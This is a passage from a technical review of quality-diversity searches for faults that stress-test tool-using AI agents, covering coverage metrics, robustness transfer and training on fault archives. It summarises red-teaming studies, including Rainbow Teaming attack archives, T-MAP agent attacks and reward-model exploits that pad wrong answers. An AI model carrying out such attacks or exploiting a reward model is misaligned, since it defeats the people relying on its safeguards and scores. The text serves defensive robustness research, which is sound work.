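At 96% coverage, the worst remaining cell was still at 0.62 of the original maximum, about eleven times the proportional figure. Between 500 and 1,000 evaluations, the search visited about 155 new cells, but the worst case did not change.

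This checks the arithmetic but not training, because the researchers assigned the repaired values directly. The case is also very favourable, since every visited cell was repaired at once and no repair harmed its neighbours. With a real agent, visiting a cell gives only a lower bound on how severe its worst fault is, and retraining on the elite leaves the cell's other faults unchecked. A new search that finds no failure above ε is evidence of repair, but the theorem requires a proven upper bound.

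### Distance to the nearest tested fault

A limit on the worst case requires some reason to think that untested faults behave like tested ones. Shihab and Afrin's metric-cover theorem supplies this with a distance between faults. The covering radius, r, is the largest distance from any possible fault to the nearest tested one. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the most that the failure rate can change per unit of distance. If no tested fault exceeds ε, then

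worst failure rate over all faults ≤ ε + L × r

Any fault has a tested neighbour within distance r. The neighbour's failure rate is at most ε, and the rate can rise by at most L × r over that distance, so the fault's failure rate is at most ε + L × r. If the measured rates could each be too low by up to ν, this limit rises by ν.

Suppose a fault delays *search* by up to 60 seconds, and the developer tests delays of 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55 seconds. Every possible delay is within 5 seconds of a tested one. If the agent fails in at most 10% of runs at each tested delay, and the failure rate never changes by more than one percentage point per second of delay, the failure rate can't exceed 15% at any delay.

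Shihab and Afrin tried the formula on their archive of reward-model attacks. They counted a different kind of edit as a distance of 1 and added 0.25 for each step in size. The steepest change they observed was 0.46 per unit of distance, and they assumed that repair would bring every tested cell down to 0.02. With the strongest 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells tested, the radius stayed at 1 and the limit at 0.48, which is higher than any attack the search had found before repair. The limit dropped to 0.02 only when all 25 cells were tested. They present these figures as an illustration, not a guarantee. The true slope may be steeper than the steepest observed, and a distance between cells ignores differences between attacks in the same cell.

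#### Is the failure rate smooth for tool faults?

No one seems to have published a measurement of how smoothly an agent's failure rate varies with the fault, but it is easy to construct sudden jumps, where no useful value of L exists. In the booking task, the cheaper flight costs 300 and the other costs 500. If *price* wrongly returns 499 for the cheaper flight, the agent still books the right one, but if it returns 501, the agent books the wrong one. Similarly, an agent that gives up after three retries recovers from a fault that lasts three calls but not from one that lasts four.

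Averaging over many tasks would smooth out some of these jumps. The price gap between flights varies from task to task, so the share of wrong bookings should grow gradually with the error in the price. But the limit then applies to the average task, and a particular task can still be much worse.

Named categories are a bigger problem because the theorem gives little reassurance about those that nobody has tested. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents repair a permission error that had previously lasted for the whole run, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. If changing one label counts as a distance of 1, L is at least 0.72 for this agent. Even if the agent never failed under any tested fault, the theorem would still allow a 72% failure rate for a fault one label away from the nearest tested one.

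Within one combination of categories, smoothness is more plausible for a numerical feature, such as the length of a delay between zero and the call's timeout. A developer could test both sides of each known limit and assume smoothness only between limits. This could still miss limits the developer doesn't know about, such as a delay after which the agent starts treating the tool as unreliable.

### Measures that do not depend on the grid

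*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses an older division of diversity into three components: variety is the number of types, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how different the types are from each other. Coverage measures only variety, so a fault set can have high coverage even if almost all its faults are stale fares or its types hardly differ.

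#### Entropy over families

The effective number of families, exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i is the share of faults in family i, reflects both how many families a fault set covers and how evenly the faults are spread among them. A set with 97 stale fares and one fault from each of three other families covers four families, but its effective number is only 1.2. The measure requires a list of families, but its value doesn't change when the developer divides an axis more finely.

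A coverage measure should describe the faults that the search proposed or that the agent trained on, not the archive's elites. An archive keeps one fault per cell, so its contents look balanced even if the search focused almost entirely on one family.

#### The Vendi score

To include disparity, a measure needs to know how similar the items are. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced for machine learning, takes any similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and meets a mathematical condition (positive semidefiniteness). For n items, it arranges the similarities in an n × n table K and computes the eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_n of K/n. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they can stand in for the family shares in the entropy formula:

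Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The score for n items is n if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are all identical. If faults from the same family have similarity 1 and faults from different families have similarity 0, the score equals the effective number of families.

For example, we can score the four elites in the booking agent's first archive by defining the similarity of two faults as the fraction of their two labels that match. The two timeouts have a similarity of 0.5, as do the two permanent faults, and all other pairs have 0. The eigenvalues are 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125, which give a score of 3.5. Three versions of the "yesterday's fare" fault that differ only in how long they last fill three cells but score 2.4.

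Even 2.4 is too high if the agent fails against all three faults because it never checks the date. A similarity function based on the agent's mistake would treat the three faults as identical and give a score of 1. The choice of similarity function therefore matters as much as the choice of axes in a grid. Friedman and Dieng also recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality, since useless items can be very diverse. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) builds the quality of each item into the score.

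Friedman and Dieng found that some image generators produced every category in a labelled dataset, yet their images had a lower Vendi score than the dataset, a difference that counting categories would not have shown. These generators resemble an archive that is full but repetitive.

A simpler measure, and the most common one based on similarity, is the average distance between pairs of items. Tava used it to track attackers during training. Su and colleagues tested it and 20 other measures on sets of 10,000 simulated points or Wikipedia texts, changing one component of diversity at a time and checking whether each measure moved in the right direction. Several measures did better than average distance on all three components. Graph entropy, which first links the items into a network, did best overall. Disparity was the hardest component to detect. The ranking may differ for faults, which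 the study did not test.

*Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a soft QD-score, a version of the QD-score without cells. Each item's value equals its quality at its own position in the descriptor space and fades with distance, and each point in the space counts only the highest value that any item has there. Near-copies add little because they cover the same area. The developer has to choose how fast the value fades instead of where to put cell borders, and the method needs numerical descriptors.

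#### Distinct tool-call sequences

For agents, a program can count behaviours directly. *T-MAP* counts the distinct sequences of tool calls that carried out an attack in full. It also measures how much the prompts in the final archive overlap in wording and how similar they are in meaning, and lower values of these two measures mean more variety. The figures below are averages over its five sets of tools.

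| Method | Distinct successful sequences | Overlap in wording | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | 1.2 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Repeated fresh attempts | 6.0 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Iterative refinement | 9.2 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Standard evolution | 12.8 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| T-MAP | 21.8 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

The similarity in meaning is the same for the first four methods, although the number of successful sequences varies tenfold. Text-based measures can therefore miss large differences in what the agent does. Counting sequences favours methods that succeed more often, because they have more chances to find new ones. T-MAP found 1.7 times as many sequences as standard evolution, but its final archives also held 1.8 times as many fully realised attacks. Comparing equal numbers of successful attacks would show whether T-MAP's were also more varied.

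For operational faults, the same count would be of sequences of calls that end in a failure. A program should first merge repeated calls. Otherwise, an agent that retries a timeout three times in one run and four times in the next would appear to fail in two ways. Some sequences also vary by chance, so the developer should compare the count with the number of failing sequences in an equal number of runs without faults.

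### Pairs of values

Covering every pair of values from different axes, instead of filling every cell, is known in software testing as pairwise coverage. The five proposed axes for tool faults have 6, 3, 4, 4 and 5 values, and the number of pairs is

18 + 24 + 24 + 30 + 12 + 12 + 15 + 16 + 20 + 20 = 191

Each fault covers ten pairs of values, one for each pair of axes. Covering every pair takes at least 30 faults, because the axes with six and five values form 30 pairs and each fault covers only one of them. At eight rollouts per fault, 30 faults take 240 rollouts, compared with 11,520 for the full grid of 1,440 cells.

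The rules about impossible combinations exclude eight of the pairs, which leaves 183. Nobody can set the fifth axis, the agent's response, in advance, so the developer would choose faults using the other four axes and record which responses appear. Those four axes have 106 pairs, including impossible ones, and need at least 24 faults.

Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that depends on three values. A one-off timeout on *pay* is dangerous because it combines a timeout, an irreversible write, and a duration of only one call. A fault set could include a timeout on *pay* that lasts for the whole run, a one-off timeout on *search*, and a one-off change of field name in *pay*. This set would cover all three pairs but omit the fault most likely to cause a double payment. Pairwise coverage works best as an easily met minimum before the search starts.

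### Failure types not yet seen

None of these measures estimates how many kinds of failure the search has missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a forest and want to know how many species they haven't caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, in which one program generates huge numbers of inputs to try to make another program crash. Each input corresponds to a captured insect, and its path through the code corresponds to the insect's species.

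The Good-Turing estimate relies on the species that have turned up exactly once, called singletons. If a sample of n contains f₁ singletons, then

chance that the next item belongs to a new species ≈ f₁ / n

Many singletons suggest that further rare species remain. In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer tested an image library for 12 hours and produced 63.6 million inputs, 447 of which took a path that no other input had taken. The chance of a new path was therefore about 7 in a million per input. After 24 hours, the chance had fallen to 8 in ten million. The program had not crashed, so this was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would crash it, provided the fuzzer kept generating inputs in the same way.

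A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of species by adding about f₁² / (2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. Its estimates in the example were rough. It gave totals of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392.

For the booking agent, a species could be a type of failure, such as paying twice after a timeout. Suppose the developer tests 200 random faults and finds 12 types of failure, five of them seen once and three seen twice. The chance that the next fault reveals a new type is about 5/200, or 2.5%, and the Chao1 estimate is about 16 types in all. The types seen only once are also the least reliable, because a single misread rollout, in which the agent failed for a reason unrelated to the fault, can add a type that doesn't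 exist.

A fault tested over several rollouts may reveal more than one type. The ratio then estimates the expected number of new types per fault. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) explains that this number is an upper limit on the chance of finding anything new, which is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug.

#### The effect of an adaptive search

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every sample is drawn independently from the same distribution. MAP-Elites violates this assumption because it builds new faults from its elites. Once the archive holds a timeout on *pay*, similar faults become much more likely than they were at the start, so early counts no longer describe what the search will generate next. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* and point out that the chance of discovering a particular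 error rises during the search.

Mutation can also remove singletons without exploring anything new. If the search mutates a fault that reveals a rare type of failure, some of the offspring will cause the same type of failure. The type then no longer counts as a singleton and the estimate falls, which makes the search look more complete than it is.

In Böhme's own experiments, however, which covered six programs and a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew, even though the fuzzer was adaptive. But the estimates could miss sudden progress. Ten minutes into the main example, the method predicted 71.7% statement coverage five minutes later, and the fuzzer reached 83.3%. A fault search tests hundreds or thousands of faults, not tens of millions, so such errors have much less time to even out.

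A developer can avoid the problem by setting aside part of the budget for random faults, drawn in the same way and without reference to the archive. The share of these faults that cause a type of failure missing from the archive directly estimates how much the archive has missed. If none of 200 random faults reveals a new type, the developer can be 95% confident that the true share is below 1.5%. This applies only to faults that the random generator can produce, which may not include those that would make a real booking service fail in a new way.

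### What a coverage report should state

A coverage report should give visited, failure and repaired coverage separately, with the number of cells behind each percentage and the rule for excluding impossible ones. It should name the versions of the agent, tools and tasks, because a change to any of them can alter the results. For failure coverage, it should give the threshold and the agent's failure rate without faults. For repaired coverage, it should give the bound ε and the evidence for it, including whether the developer searched each cell again or only retested the old elites. Any worst-case claim also requires the distance between faults, the covering radius and the reason for believing the value of L.

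The map should include the number of valid faults and rollouts in each cell, so readers can distinguish a cell where 40 faults were tried and none succeeded from one where only three were tried. The effective number of families among all proposed faults would show whether the search mostly proposed faults of one kind, and a separate random sample would give some idea of what it missed.

For the booking agent, the core of the report would fit in a few lines:

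The search tried 153 valid faults in seven of nine cells. In four cells, it found a fault that makes the agent fail in more than 30% of runs. After retraining, the upper bound on the failure rate is below 20% in two of these four cells, and the higher bound of the other two is 35%. The other three visited cells were not retested. One cell is empty because every proposed fault made the task impossible, and the other is empty because the search proposed nothing for it. There is no known upper bound on the failure rate for the worst fault in the grid.

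## Does archived variety make agents more robust?

The case for training an agent on an archive of faults rests on four claims:

1. A collapsed adversary leaves some fault families out of the agent's training.
2. An agent that learns to handle one family does not automatically learn to handle the others.
3. An archive supplies the missing families.
4. Training on the archive makes the agent more robust than training on an equally large fault set chosen in another way.

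The last claim is the hardest to establish, because an archive could easily be better than a thousand stale fares and still be no better than a thousand random faults, which are much easier to find. No published experiment seems to test all four claims on tool faults. Experiments with tool-using agents show how far robustness carries over between families, but the evidence on archives as training data comes from chat models and reward models.

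### Families that drop out of training

In the worked example of collapse, the booking agent still fails on 40% of timeouts when the adversary all but stops generating them. By step 50, only about one fault in 22,000 is a timeout, so the agent gets almost no practice handling them.

Training the agent at the same time may not prevent this narrowing. Once the agent rechecks fares, stale fares stop earning a reward, but an adversary that hardly ever proposes timeouts has little chance of finding that they now earn a higher reward. In Tava's experiments, the attacker narrowed even when the defender trained alongside it. Those experiments concern attack prompts, and nobody seems to have measured how many families a tool-fault adversary would abandon.

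The claim also depends on the adversary supplying all the training faults. If the developer mixes in a balanced list of known families, as *Agent-Reflex* does, timeouts stay in training whatever the adversary proposes. The agent then misses only the families absent from both sources.

### Whether robustness carries over

*AgentRobustBench* trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 3,905 tasks, each with one disturbance. The disturbances covered typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions, but no training task contained an error from a tool. The table shows the percentage accuracy of this model, of one trained by the same method on clean tasks, and of the model before either training.

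| Disturbance in the test | In the disturbed training set | Before training | Trained on clean tasks | Trained on disturbed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.8 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| Typing errors and rewording | Yes | 59.4 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| Duplicate or similar tools | Yes | 41.3 | 49.5 | 49.6 |
| Misleading tool names and descriptions | Yes | 16.2 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Error from the first tool call | No | 37.1 | 32.3 | 41.2 |

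Only the last row concerns tool faults. Training on other disturbances closed about 27% of the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under tool errors, which is evidence that some robustness carries over. The improvement came entirely from a drop in failures where the model made no second call. The model trained on clean tasks failed 808 of the 1,194 tests with tool errors, making no second call in 380 of them and a wrong one in 428. After training on disturbed tasks, the model failed 702 tests, making no second call in about 240 and a wrong one in about 462.

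That habit is enough in this benchmark because every error clears after the first call. It would not help the booking agent notice that a fare was from yesterday. Even for timeouts, success depends on how long the fault lasts. The model trained on clean tasks recovered from a single timeout in 47.7% of cases, but in only 14.6% when the timeout could recur up to three times. Clean training had also made the model worse at handling tool errors, so more than half of the apparent gain from disturbed training may only restore ability that the model lost in clean training.

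In a smaller but cleaner comparison, the developers made two training sets of equal size. The first contained typing errors and duplicate tools, and the second also contained misleading tool descriptions. On tests with misleading descriptions, accuracy was 18.8% after training without disturbances, 23.0% after training on the first set, and 30.3% after training on the second. The first set thus produced a little over a third of the second set's improvement. These disturbances affect what the agent knows about its tools before it calls them, so the proportion may differ for faults in tool returns.

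Direct practice doesn't always help either. Accuracy with duplicate tools was almost the same after clean and disturbed training, although the disturbed set contained many such tasks. The developers suspect the model is too small to learn the distinction. If so, an archive could fill its duplicate-tool cells without making this agent more robust.

#### Training on one kind of change at a time

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of three kinds of training change. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate successful runs on map queries and calculations, then altered 30% of the examples in one of three ways:

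- **Changed feedback:** a tool's return announces a change, such as a new parameter value or a replacement tool, and the example shows how to adapt.
- **Fatal errors:** a necessary tool fails, no alternative exists, and the example ends with a refusal.
- **Renamed tools:** the tools have different names or reworded descriptions.

They tested each version in four situations. In the first, a tool keeps its familiar name, but its description includes an instruction not to use it. In the second, a tool returns a notice that it is obsolete, along with the name of its replacement. In the third, two tools have to run in the reverse of their training order. In the fourth, a fatal error makes the task impossible. The first three results columns show the drop in accuracy from an unchanged environment, in percentage points. The last shows how often the agent correctly refuses.

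| Altered training examples | Forbidden tool | Replaced tool | Reversed order | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Changed feedback | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Renamed tools | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

The replaced tool and the fatal error are the two tests closest to operational faults, and robustness to one barely carried over to the other. An agent that learned to follow a redirection almost never refused an impossible task, and one that learned to refuse still lost 36.5 points when a tool's output included the name of its replacement. The booking agent would likewise need separate practice in switching to another payment tool and in telling the traveller that no payment tool works.

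Transfer was stronger when two situations required the same habit. Training with renamed tools recovered about 17 of the 28 points lost in a test that reversed the order of two tools, even though no training example reversed that order. Lv and colleagues explain that new names force the model to read the descriptions, which also state the new order. This supports sorting faults by remedy, because practice with one fault can then substitute for practice with others in the same cell.

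The last row is the best evidence here that variety matters in itself. With the same share of altered examples, the mixture did about as well as the best single kind on each test, and much better overall. But Lv and colleagues chose the three kinds after diagnosing the agent's weaknesses, without an archive. The training data excluded the exact variations used in the tests but included redirections and fatal errors, so only the forbidden tool and the reversed order test transfer to kinds of change absent from training.

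### Whether the archive finds the missing families

MAP-Elites keeps a fault of every type it finds, but a simpler search may find as many types. Shihab and Afrin compared four searches on their 25-cell grid of attacks on reward models. Each search could test 45 edits per maths problem. The table gives the share of cells with at least one exploit, or successful attack, in the main comparison on 107 problems and in a repeat on 54 of them. In the repeat, they also took the largest score rise for each problem and averaged these across problems.

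| Search | Cells with an exploit | The same, in the repeat | Average largest rise, in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell in turn | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.024 |
| Random | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.022 |
| MAP-Elites | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.021 |
| Strongest exploit only | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.009 |

The archive found exploits in two to three times as many cells as the search for a single strongest exploit, which supports the claim that it supplies missing families. But it found no more than random search and did slightly worse than trying every cell. The budget of 45 tests was enough to try all 25 cells, so a more sophisticated search had little room to improve on the simpler methods.

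The 36-cell grid proposed for tool faults is in much the same position. Its three axes describe the fault and the tool, so a program can set all three labels directly. Suppose the program draws 360 faults with equal probability for each cell, an average of ten per cell. The chance that any given cell stays empty is

(35/36)³⁶⁰ ≈ 0.004%

and the chance that at least one of the 36 stays empty is about 0.14%. Random faults would therefore cover the possible cells as well as MAP-Elites does. The archive's advantage would have to come from finding stronger faults within the cells, or from an axis such as the agent's response, which nobody can set in advance.

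An archive may be more useful when the space has more cells or the cells are harder to fill. In Rainbow Teaming's grid of 100 cells, searches that reused stored prompts across cells did better than searches that started from scratch. Its attack prompts are harder to write for a particular cell than a timeout that a program generates.

### Archives as training data

Samvelyan and colleagues also used Rainbow Teaming's archives to make a chat model safer. They built 15 archives, containing 1,500 prompts in total, against Llama 2-chat 7B. A larger model wrote safe refusals to the prompts in 12 of the archives, and Llama 2-chat 7B learned to imitate those refusals. They kept the other three archives for testing.

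| Attack on the model | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts from the other archives, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| The same prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| PAIR, a separate attack method | 14% | 0% |
| A new Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |

The training had little effect on general ability. Accuracy fell from 22.4% to 21.9% on a set of school maths problems and from 41.2% to 40.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

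The first two rows overstate the model's robustness, because the test archives came from the same search method and model version as the training archives, so their prompts probably had much in common. The new search, which could adapt to the trained model, still filled 39% of its final archive with successful prompts. The PAIR result shows that training also helped against another attack method, though PAIR had been far less successful to begin with.

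This experiment shows that training on archives can help, but not that the archives were better than other training data, because Samvelyan and colleagues did not train a second copy of the model on 1,200 prompts from another source. Random prompts, or many variants of one strong attack, might have taught the model to refuse just as well.

#### The same repair from four sources

Shihab and Afrin did make this comparison for a reward model. They collected exploits from 53 problems and trained the model to score each edited solution below the original. One version learned from the archive's exploits, and others from random, exhaustive or strongest-only sets. A further control trained only on unedited solutions. All versions had the same number of training steps and a limit of 20 exploits, of which the archive supplied 20 and the other sources 13. Shihab and Afrin then attacked each version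 with new searches on 54 other problems.

| Source of the exploits | Problems with an exploit, out of 54 | Average largest rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 8 | 0.0212 |
| Archive | 2 to 4 | 0.0060 to 0.0092 |
| Random | 2 | 0.0043 to 0.0048 |
| Exhaustive | 2 | 0.0042 to 0.0048 |
| Strongest only | 2 | 0.0048 to 0.0053 |
| None, unedited solutions only | 8 | 0.0212 |

The ranges cover three training runs for the archive and two for each of the others. A difference of one or two problems out of 54 doesn't show that the archive was worse, but nothing suggests that it was better. Shihab and Afrin attribute the repair to training on exploits in general, because the control without exploits changed nothing. They claim no advantage for the archive as a source of training data.

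A defender of archives can reply that this archive lacked variety, because all 20 of its exploits came from one family, which pads a wrong answer with sentences that appear to check it. This reward model averages the scores of all steps, so a few highly rated sentences can raise the overall score. Training on the strongest exploits alone was enough to teach the model about padding. Shihab and Afrin had also planned to hold one family back from training, but every exploit in the training half belonged to that family, so nothing was left to train on.

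The reply is fair, and it limits what we can conclude from the experiment about a model with several separate weaknesses. Developers could first test an agent on a few hundred random faults, which takes little effort. If it fails in only one way, they have little reason to build an archive for training.

### A fair comparison on tool faults

Shihab and Afrin describe a test protocol with separate problems for training and testing, a reserved family, equal budgets and a new search after repair. Their own experiments carried out most of it, apart from a working test on the reserved family. A version for tool faults would start with several copies of one agent and train each on a different fault set of the same size:

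- the elites of an archive;
- the strongest faults from the same search, whatever their cells;
- the output of an adversary rewarded only for failures;
- random valid faults, with equal numbers from each family;
- no faults.

Every method would get the same total number of rollouts, including those it uses to find and retest faults. The developer would also apply the same validity checks to every fault set. Otherwise, a difference could arise because one set contained more impossible tasks.

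Comparing the archive with the set of strongest faults would show whether variety helps when the search is the same. Comparing it with the balanced random set would show whether searching for strong faults is worth the effort once every family is present. The second comparison matters more in practice, because a developer could use a balanced random set instead of an archive.

The test should include new tasks and at least one fault family that none of the fault sets contains, such as plausible but wrong prices. After training, the developer should run a new search for faults against each agent, with the same budget. Using only MAP-Elites for this search would be unfair, because the agent trained on an archive has practised against faults from that method. The developer should also measure success without faults and under families that got little practice, since an agent that learns to retry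 after every error might make more double payments.

Such a test needs about 1,570 independent rollouts per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two agents that succeed about half the time, at the usual 5% significance level. The real number is higher because repeated attempts at the same task are not independent and a second training run can produce a different agent.

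### Stale elites

Retraining changes the agent, but the qualities stored in the archive were measured on the old one. Suppose the elite for permanently changed field names has a recorded quality of 0.70, and retraining reduces the agent's failure rate on it to 0.05. A new fault in the same cell makes the retrained agent fail at a rate of 0.40. The archive rejects the new fault because 0.40 is lower than the recorded 0.70, even though the retrained agent fails on it far more often than on the elite.

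In Rainbow Teaming, training reduced the success rate of prompts in held-out archives from 92% to 0.3%, so almost every prompt that used to work now failed. An archive that kept the old scores would have rejected many of the prompts that the new search found.

The developer can fix this by rerunning the elites after each round of training and replacing their scores before the search resumes. For a grid of 36 cells and 20 rollouts per elite, this takes 720 rollouts per round. Ten rounds take 7,200, two and a half times the 2,880 rollouts of the original search. The developer could save some of these rollouts by retesting a few elites first and rerunning the whole archive only if their scores have changed.

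Retesting can also change which fault should hold the cell. A fault that lost to the old elite may now be stronger than it, especially if it exploits a different weakness, but the developer can find it only if the rejected faults were kept. Old elites that no longer work are still worth keeping in a separate list of regression tests, because later training may cause the agent to forget how to handle them.

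### Evolving both sides

The same problem arises when two sides of a game evolve against each other. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, built an algorithm, GAME, that alternates between them. In their main experiment, a Red army and a Blue army follow evolved decision rules. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws 100 random Blue strategies and keeps them fixed.
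2. It searches for Red strategies, with a separate archive of 25 cells for each Blue opponent.
3. It sorts the Red elites into 100 groups by behaviour and keeps the best of each group.
4. It fixes these 100 Red strategies and searches for Blue strategies against them, then keeps alternating.

When a side's turn comes again, its old scores are from matches against opponents that are no longer used. Rerunning every old elite against every new opponent would take 250,000 matches, more than twice the 100,000 in each search. GAME instead reruns only the 100 strategies that represented the side last time, which takes 10,000 matches.

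Anne and colleagues ran each version of the algorithm three times. Without the reruns of old elites, the best strategies were significantly weaker, but about 90% of each generation's representatives posed a new kind of challenge, judged by how they changed their opponents' ranking. With the reruns, this share declined from about 80% to 60%. Old elites gave the search a better start but kept it closer to old ideas. For the same reason, a developer who reuses old faults may want to spend part of each round on new ones.

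Another version of the algorithm kept only one strategy per opponent instead of a varied archive, and by the end it produced almost nothing new. Its best strategies differed more from run to run but were not significantly weaker than the full algorithm's.

In two other games, soft-robot wrestling and a card game, alternating found stronger strategies than searching one side against fixed opponents, but it filled less of the space. Keeping the agent fixed is therefore better for a developer who wants to map its weaknesses. Alternation suits repeated training, but if the agent is a language model, its side would take far more computation. GAME gets 100 new opponents from one search of 100,000 quick matches, while each new version of the agent takes a training run, so a developer could train only a handful of agents instead of 100.

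#### Training against earlier opponents

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a growing list of opponents in Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. In each round, a language model mutates warriors, and MAP-Elites stores them by how many processes they start and how much memory they reach. The best warrior then joins the list of opponents that the next round's warriors have to beat. Keeping the best warriors from all earlier rounds on the list prevents the search from cycling through the same strategies.

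Warriors evolved in single rounds, each against one opponent, could together defeat or match 283 of 294 human-written warriors, but each alone defeated only about 28%. A collection of specialists can therefore cover nearly every opponent even though each member is fragile, but that is little help to a developer who has to deploy one agent. As the rounds continued, new warriors did better against the human-written ones, which were not used in the search. This supports training one agent against many opponents, though some of the improvement may come from the longer search, since later rounds could also start from earlier champions.

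Kumar and colleagues report that preserving diversity within a round helps in Core War. This is evidence about finding a strong warrior rather than choosing training faults, because only one champion per round joins the list of opponents that later warriors face. The variety among those opponents comes from the sequence of champions, and the archive's cells contribute to it only indirectly.

The equivalent for the booking agent would be to keep faults from every earlier round in the training mix. The agent would go on practising with stale fares while it learned to handle timeouts. But each new round would make up a smaller share of the mix. If every round adds the same number of faults and the developer samples them all equally, the newest faults make up half the mix in the second round but only a tenth in the tenth, so the developer may need to sample recent faults more often.
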